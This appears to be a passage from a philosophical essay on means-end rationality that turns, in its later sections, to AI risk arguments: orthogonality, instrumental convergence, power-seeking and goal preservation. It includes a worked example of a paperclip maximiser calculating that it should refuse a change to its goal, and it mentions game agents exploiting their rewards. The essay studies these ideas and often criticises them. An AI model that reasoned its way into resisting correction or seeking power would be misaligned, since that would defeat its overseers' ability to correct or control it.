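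A defender of the wide-scope reading can answer that the precept Kant has in mind is "study", not the general principle about means and ends. On either reading, "study" no longer binds the student once she gives up the test. But the defender must then explain how it bound her before, since the wide-scope reading does not let us derive a separate requirement to study from her purpose and her belief. Perhaps it bound her only in the sense that she could not coherently ignore it while keeping both. That explanation is a little strained, so Kant's remark slightly favours the narrow-scope reading.

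The remark also fits an intermediate reading that Schroeder proposed in 2012: E → R(not-B or M). If the student intends to pass, she is required either to intend to study or to stop believing that she must. Schroeder likes this version because it explains where the requirement gets its authority. The student imposes it on herself by willing the end, much as a legislature imposes a law by passing it, and she can repeal it by giving up the end. He finds it mysterious what could impose a requirement on all rational agents at once.

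As interpretations of Kant, Schroeder's account is more convincing about the wording, and Hill's better explains the poisoner. On the wide-scope reading, the requirement binds everyone. This does not seem to be a problem for the reading as an account of rationality, because a ban on a certain combination of attitudes can apply to all agents without requiring any of them to pursue a particular end.

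### Whether anyone ought to be coherent

All these readings leave open whether the ruler has any reason to be coherent. Broome originally thought that people ought to satisfy the means-end requirement, but later regarded this as an open question. The usefulness of a general tendency to be coherent does not show that the ruler has such a reason. A person can have a reason to cultivate a tendency without having a reason to act on it every time, and coherence would mainly help the ruler commit murder.

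Niko Kolodny argues that the "ought" is only apparent. Somebody who notices that her attitudes conflict should form a view about which one to change. When we then tell her that rationality requires the change, we are pointing out something she already believes she has conclusive reason to do. That belief, which may be false, makes the demand feel authoritative to her. This explains why irrationality seems to her to matter even if there is no reason to avoid it as such.

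The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample to Kolodny's account. A woman knows that she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. That account implies that she has simply failed, because she has gone against her own judgment about her reasons. Yet she seems to have satisfied one requirement, since her means now fit her end. The student may also be incoherent without having any opinion about whether there is reason to pass or to study.

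For Raz, incoherence is a sign that someone's capacity for agency is working badly, not a breach of duty. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, describes the "virtues of agency" that Raz recognises, dispositions that generally help people achieve what they set out to do. Good eyesight is valuable in the same general way, though seeing clearly on a particular occasion may have no value. Raz can therefore say that the ruler who shrinks from the killing is functioning badly but has no reason to function better. The main objection is that a charge of incoherence seems to call for a response. If we point out to the student that she intends to pass but does not intend to study, we are telling her to change something, whereas if we tell her that her eyesight is poor, we are not telling her to see better.

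Michael Bratman thinks there is a reason to be coherent. He argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that someone who intends an end but not the means she believes necessary is failing to govern herself in that respect. He can also answer the problem of the ruler who cannot change his end. Such a ruler cannot govern himself in this matter, so he has no reason to be coherent that could become a reason to kill. Brunero objects that the ruler might not know that his intention is fixed. The ruler might reflect carefully and decide to kill his rival, which looks like self-government. The reason to be coherent would then still apply and would support the killing. One can also doubt that people always have a reason to govern themselves, especially when they would be doing so to commit murder.

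More recent work often calls this kind of coherence "structural rationality" and contrasts it with responding well to one's reasons. Some philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, deny that coherence is a separate requirement. They argue that when a person's attitudes conflict, her reasons already fail to support at least one of them. This is difficult to maintain when an end is permissible but not required. Suppose that a man may go to the supermarket or stay at home, and would have to cycle to get there. His reasons permit him to intend the trip, and they also permit him not to intend to cycle, but he is incoherent if he does both. Kiesewetter replies that the man is liable to waste effort on a plan he will not carry out. That is often true, but it treats his mistake as a misuse of effort, and he would be incoherent even if the plan took no effort.

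The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2023 survey concludes that deep challenges remain for every position. Philosophers agree more about the requirement itself. Kurt Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reports that most philosophers who accept any basic requirements of coherence include a means-end requirement among them, though he argues against including it. The least controversial claim is that the student's combination of attitudes is irrational, but it is much less clear that she has a reason to avoid it.

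### How little the requirement asks

The requirement covers fewer cases than phrases like "take the means to your ends" suggest. It applies only to means that a person believes are necessary, and more exactly only when she believes that *intending* them is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments. She may also believe that she cannot pull the tooth without causing pain, but she does not have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends to hurt the patient.

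The requirement also depends on timing. A new doctoral student who knows that she will eventually have to submit final paperwork need not intend to do so yet, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, adds that people need some time to adjust their intentions, so a short delay is not irrational. Raz concludes from restrictions like these that there may be very few opportunities to violate the requirement. Sergio Tenenbaum proposes a broader theory, on which it is irrational to pursue an end while knowingly failing to pursue any sufficient means to it. Brunero thinks that this theory has counterexamples, and that it is much harder to formulate a requirement for means that are merely sufficient.

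The requirement also does not forbid people to change their ends. If the student gives up the test, she complies with the requirement on the wide-scope reading, and it no longer applies to her on the narrow-scope reading, so she does not violate it on either. Some philosophers think a separate requirement forbids abandoning intentions arbitrarily, but even if they are right, it would not forbid her to change her mind for a reason.

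Expected-utility maximisation is a far more demanding standard. It gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that option:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent should choose an option with the highest total. Suppose now the student thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of passing without studying and a 90 per cent chance if she studies. Passing has a utility of 100 for her, failing has a utility of 0, and the effort of studying has a disutility of 20. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, and that of not studying is 40, so she should study. If the disutility of the effort were 60, the expected utility of studying would be only 30, and she should not study. The means-end requirement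 does not determine what she should do in either case, because she does not believe that studying is necessary for passing.

The two standards also differ on changes of mind. An expected-utility maximiser ranks every option by her present preferences, including options that would alter what she wants later. Suppose the student could take a summer job that she expects would make her stop caring about the test. If she now cares about passing, the greater risk of failing counts against the job, even though she would not mind failing by the time it happened. If her preferences changed without her choosing it, she would maximise according to the new ones. The means-end requirement gives her no reason to protect her present end. She can take the job, lose interest in the test and stop intending to pass without ever being incoherent.

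## What follows for the goals of AI systems

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI also depend on separating skill at finding means from the choice of ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends two theses about artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence. Together, the theses suggest that a very capable machine might pursue a worthless goal and do dangerous things to achieve it.

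### Intelligence as skill with means

Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever and maximising the number of paperclips. Kant would deny that a fully rational being could pursue paperclips regardless of the consequences, since he held that reason limits the ends we may adopt. But Bostrom's thesis concerns only intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is close to what Kant called skill, which he thought a poisoner could have plenty of.

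Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom likewise says that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent who understood them, a machine might reason perfectly about means while lacking the faculty needed to understand those facts.

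Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate on their own, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. He admits a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

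A Kantian can accept all of this. If Korsgaard is right that willing an end involves seeing some reason to pursue it, then a machine that makes paperclips without seeing any reason to is not willing an end, but it could still use up the world's steel. An objection to Bostrom therefore also has to show that any system capable enough to be dangerous must be an agent that has to answer for its ends, and that answering for them would change what the system does.

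### Whether a capable agent must question its ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come close to supplying this premise. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI threatens human survival from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but not on the same reading. We expect to lose control of a superintelligence because we imagine it as having general intelligence, like ours but much greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

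Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, decide that it was not, and stop. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would never do the same must say that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them as a result, or would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so it would be strange if a much greater intellect did not.

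They also consider using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. They accept that a machine with only this kind of intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it would threaten human survival, since chess programs play better than any human and pose no such threat. But a chess program is harmless because it has no information about anything except chess, and its failure to reflect on whether winning is worthwhile has little to do with that. A system that could find means to its goal in almost any environment would be a much better test of their claim, and it is harder to see why such a system would be safe.

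Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and leaves open how often it would, but argues that it would rarely revise the goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, a machine needs a standard of comparison. A paperclip maximiser's standard is the number of paperclips, and it will usually get more of them by keeping its current goal. If it switched because ecosystems seemed worthier, Häggström says, its goal had all along been to maximise paperclips only until something worthier came along.

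This defence of the orthogonality thesis works partly by definition, because anything that changes its mind for moral reasons is counted as never having been a pure maximiser. Most humans are not pure maximisers, and we still need to know whether the machines people build would be. Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, not a sign of intelligence. He may be right, but that is hard to establish without assuming that everyone has a fixed final goal to be confused about.

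Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes a simpler point, which I think is decisive against any claim of necessity.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which leaves open whether greater intelligence brings better moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it, since a change would usually mean getting less of what it now wants.

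Humans revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. The first is that our truly final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise either. This account of human goals is narrow, because people also value things like friendship for their own sake and sometimes change their minds about them. The second is that processes independent of a machine's reasoning may fix its goals. This explanation is more promising, but whether it holds depends on how people train machines.

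Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they morally ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung argues that this view does not guarantee that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would act well, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. Its defenders accept that a professor of ethics could always give the right answer without caring about acting on it. They say only that the professor's judgments would not be sincere moral judgments. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the view would imply only that the machine had not meant what it said. The same answer works against a Kantian who denies that such a machine really wills its end.

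### What training tends to produce

None of this shows which goals AI systems are likely to have. The orthogonality thesis would be true even if every machine ever built were kind. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts depend on each other. If so, it might be difficult to remove morality from a system without damaging its general ability to solve problems, and bad superintelligences would be possible but unusual.

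Against this, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a numerical reward. Developers can train systems to earn almost any reward very well, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could also produce the broad abilities a superintelligence would need.

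He also suggests that the reward determines the system's final goal, but this is less certain. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and where there were plenty of them, it collected them and ignored the chests. Cases like this make a system's goals harder to predict from its training, but they give no reason to expect greater intelligence to improve those goals.

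Thorstad thinks such mistakes are less likely in language models, which learn from text about nearly every area of human life. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan but, for the reason Dung gives, much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to carry it out.

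### Means that only improve the odds

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent can do more to achieve its goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Other commonly proposed intermediate goals are acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's current final goals.

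On one common interpretation, Kant himself used an argument of this kind to support a duty to help others (Sharadin 2024, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*). Limited beings will sometimes need help, whatever their ends are, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. A machine powerful enough to manage without help would not have this reason.

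The means-end requirement is too weak to support Bostrom's thesis. It applies only to means that an agent believes are necessary, whereas extra resources usually only make success more likely. A machine that already has enough wire to fill an order for paperclips does not violate the requirement by turning down a second factory. Survival is more often necessary, since a robot cannot fetch coffee if it has been destroyed. But if its goal is only that somebody fetch the coffee, another robot could do it, and Bostrom points out that software can make exact copies of itself.

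Bostrom therefore needs a principle about means that promote a goal without being necessary to it, and Sharadin argues that this is harder to state than it looks. The obvious proposal, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose a lecturer will probably publish regularly, and so has about a 91 per cent chance of getting tenure. Publishing only sporadically would give her a 75 per cent chance, and not publishing at all a 0.1 per cent chance. If the baseline is her chance beforehand, sporadic publication counts against her getting tenure, which seems absurd when it is so much better than publishing nothing.

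Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with one another. Doing *a* rather than *b* promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | a) > P(G | b)

The claim that acquiring enormous resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete without specifying the alternative. Seizing a power station might help a machine make paperclips if the alternative is doing nothing, but if the machine could buy electricity instead, the seizure might only provoke a fight. Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports the alarming version of Bostrom's argument.

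The criticism is fair, but it does not remove the worry. An expected-utility maximiser compares all its options anyway, so a defender of Bostrom can ask which option would be best for most final goals. That depends on the options available. If the system can buy electricity cheaply and reliably, seizing the power station may be the best option for very few goals.

### Whether an agent may give up its goal

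Bostrom thinks agents would have an especially basic reason to protect their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them later. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, but abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Before the change, the agent may have been doing everything the goal required, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

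Southan defended *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* in a thread of the same name on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said the paper denies only that abandoning it is irrational. The abstract does not mention the wide-scope reading. When a commenter raised it, Southan described the wide-scope and narrow-scope readings as different theories of what rationality requires of an agent with a goal, and did not base his defence on either. He does not need to choose between them, because an agent without the goal cannot violate the requirement on either reading.

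One critic in the thread replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She does not press it. The paper's view would imply that she is never irrational, since on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic objects that she did want one on the first day, and that pressing the button was a necessary means to it.

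Whether Marian is incoherent depends on her state of mind on the first day. If she still intends to have a blue wall, believes that she must intend to press the button to get one, and does not intend to press it, she is incoherent at that moment, whatever happens overnight. But if she gives up the intention to paint the wall as she decides against the button, she is not incoherent. Southan and his co-authors are right about agents that give up their goals, but not about agents that keep a goal while knowingly arranging to lose it.

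An expected-utility maximiser is under more pressure to keep its goal. Suppose that an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It expects to make 100 if it keeps its goal, but only 10 if it accepts a change that will soon have it making staples instead. Judging by its present goal, it calculates:

EU(refuse) = 100

EU(accept) = 10

A paperclip maximiser would refuse to be changed into a staple maximiser, however many staples it expected to make, because it now places no value on staples. Accepting would be a mistake by the standard of maximisation, but it need not be incoherent. The agent could give up the end of maximising paperclips in accepting the change, and would then have no end to which refusing was a necessary means.

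This result depends on the agent judging the future by its present goal. A commenter in the thread describes a different agent, which judges each moment by the goal it will have at that moment. If that agent expected to make 500 staples after the change, and valued each as much as it now values a paperclip, it would compare 100 with 510 and accept the change. The commenter points out that such agents would want to rewrite themselves immediately to have goals that were very easy to achieve. That would make them useless for most purposes, so developers have a reason to avoid building them.

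Even an agent that judges by its present goal will sometimes agree to change that goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI telling a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this will produce the most paperclips. Bostrom mentions less dramatic cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

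Southan accepts that AI systems might well protect their goals, but argues that this would follow from how they value the future, not from instrumental rationality alone. This limits the convergence thesis, which was supposed to apply even to agents whose design we know almost nothing about.

### How far convergence predicts power-seeking

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to ask what instrumentally rational agents would do if their desires were selected at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, one towards preserving one's desires. He also finds a bias towards "choices which afford more choices later on" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026). These are tendencies across many possible sets of desires, and a particular agent's desires might favour the opposite choices.

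In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals, but Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that it is one. He models an agent that maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he assigns utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He shows that power is a convergent goal to some degree on several definitions of power.

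He also proves that this will often not help us predict what an agent does. If one option would give it control of a shipping company and another control of a hospital, we may be unable to say which offers more power until we know what the agent wants. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be well placed to achieve almost any goal, so we need to know much less about its goal.

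Thorstad is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the catastrophic conclusion. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, including an influential one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, establish the third claim.

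A defender of Bostrom can rightly reply that we cannot assume a machine will share Thorstad's scruples, but the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to assume it will lack them either. A slight flaw in its values would also not be enough to make it dangerous in the way Bostrom fears. Thorstad's example is a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned in a sense but unlikely to disempower anyone. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it was willing to accept that outcome.
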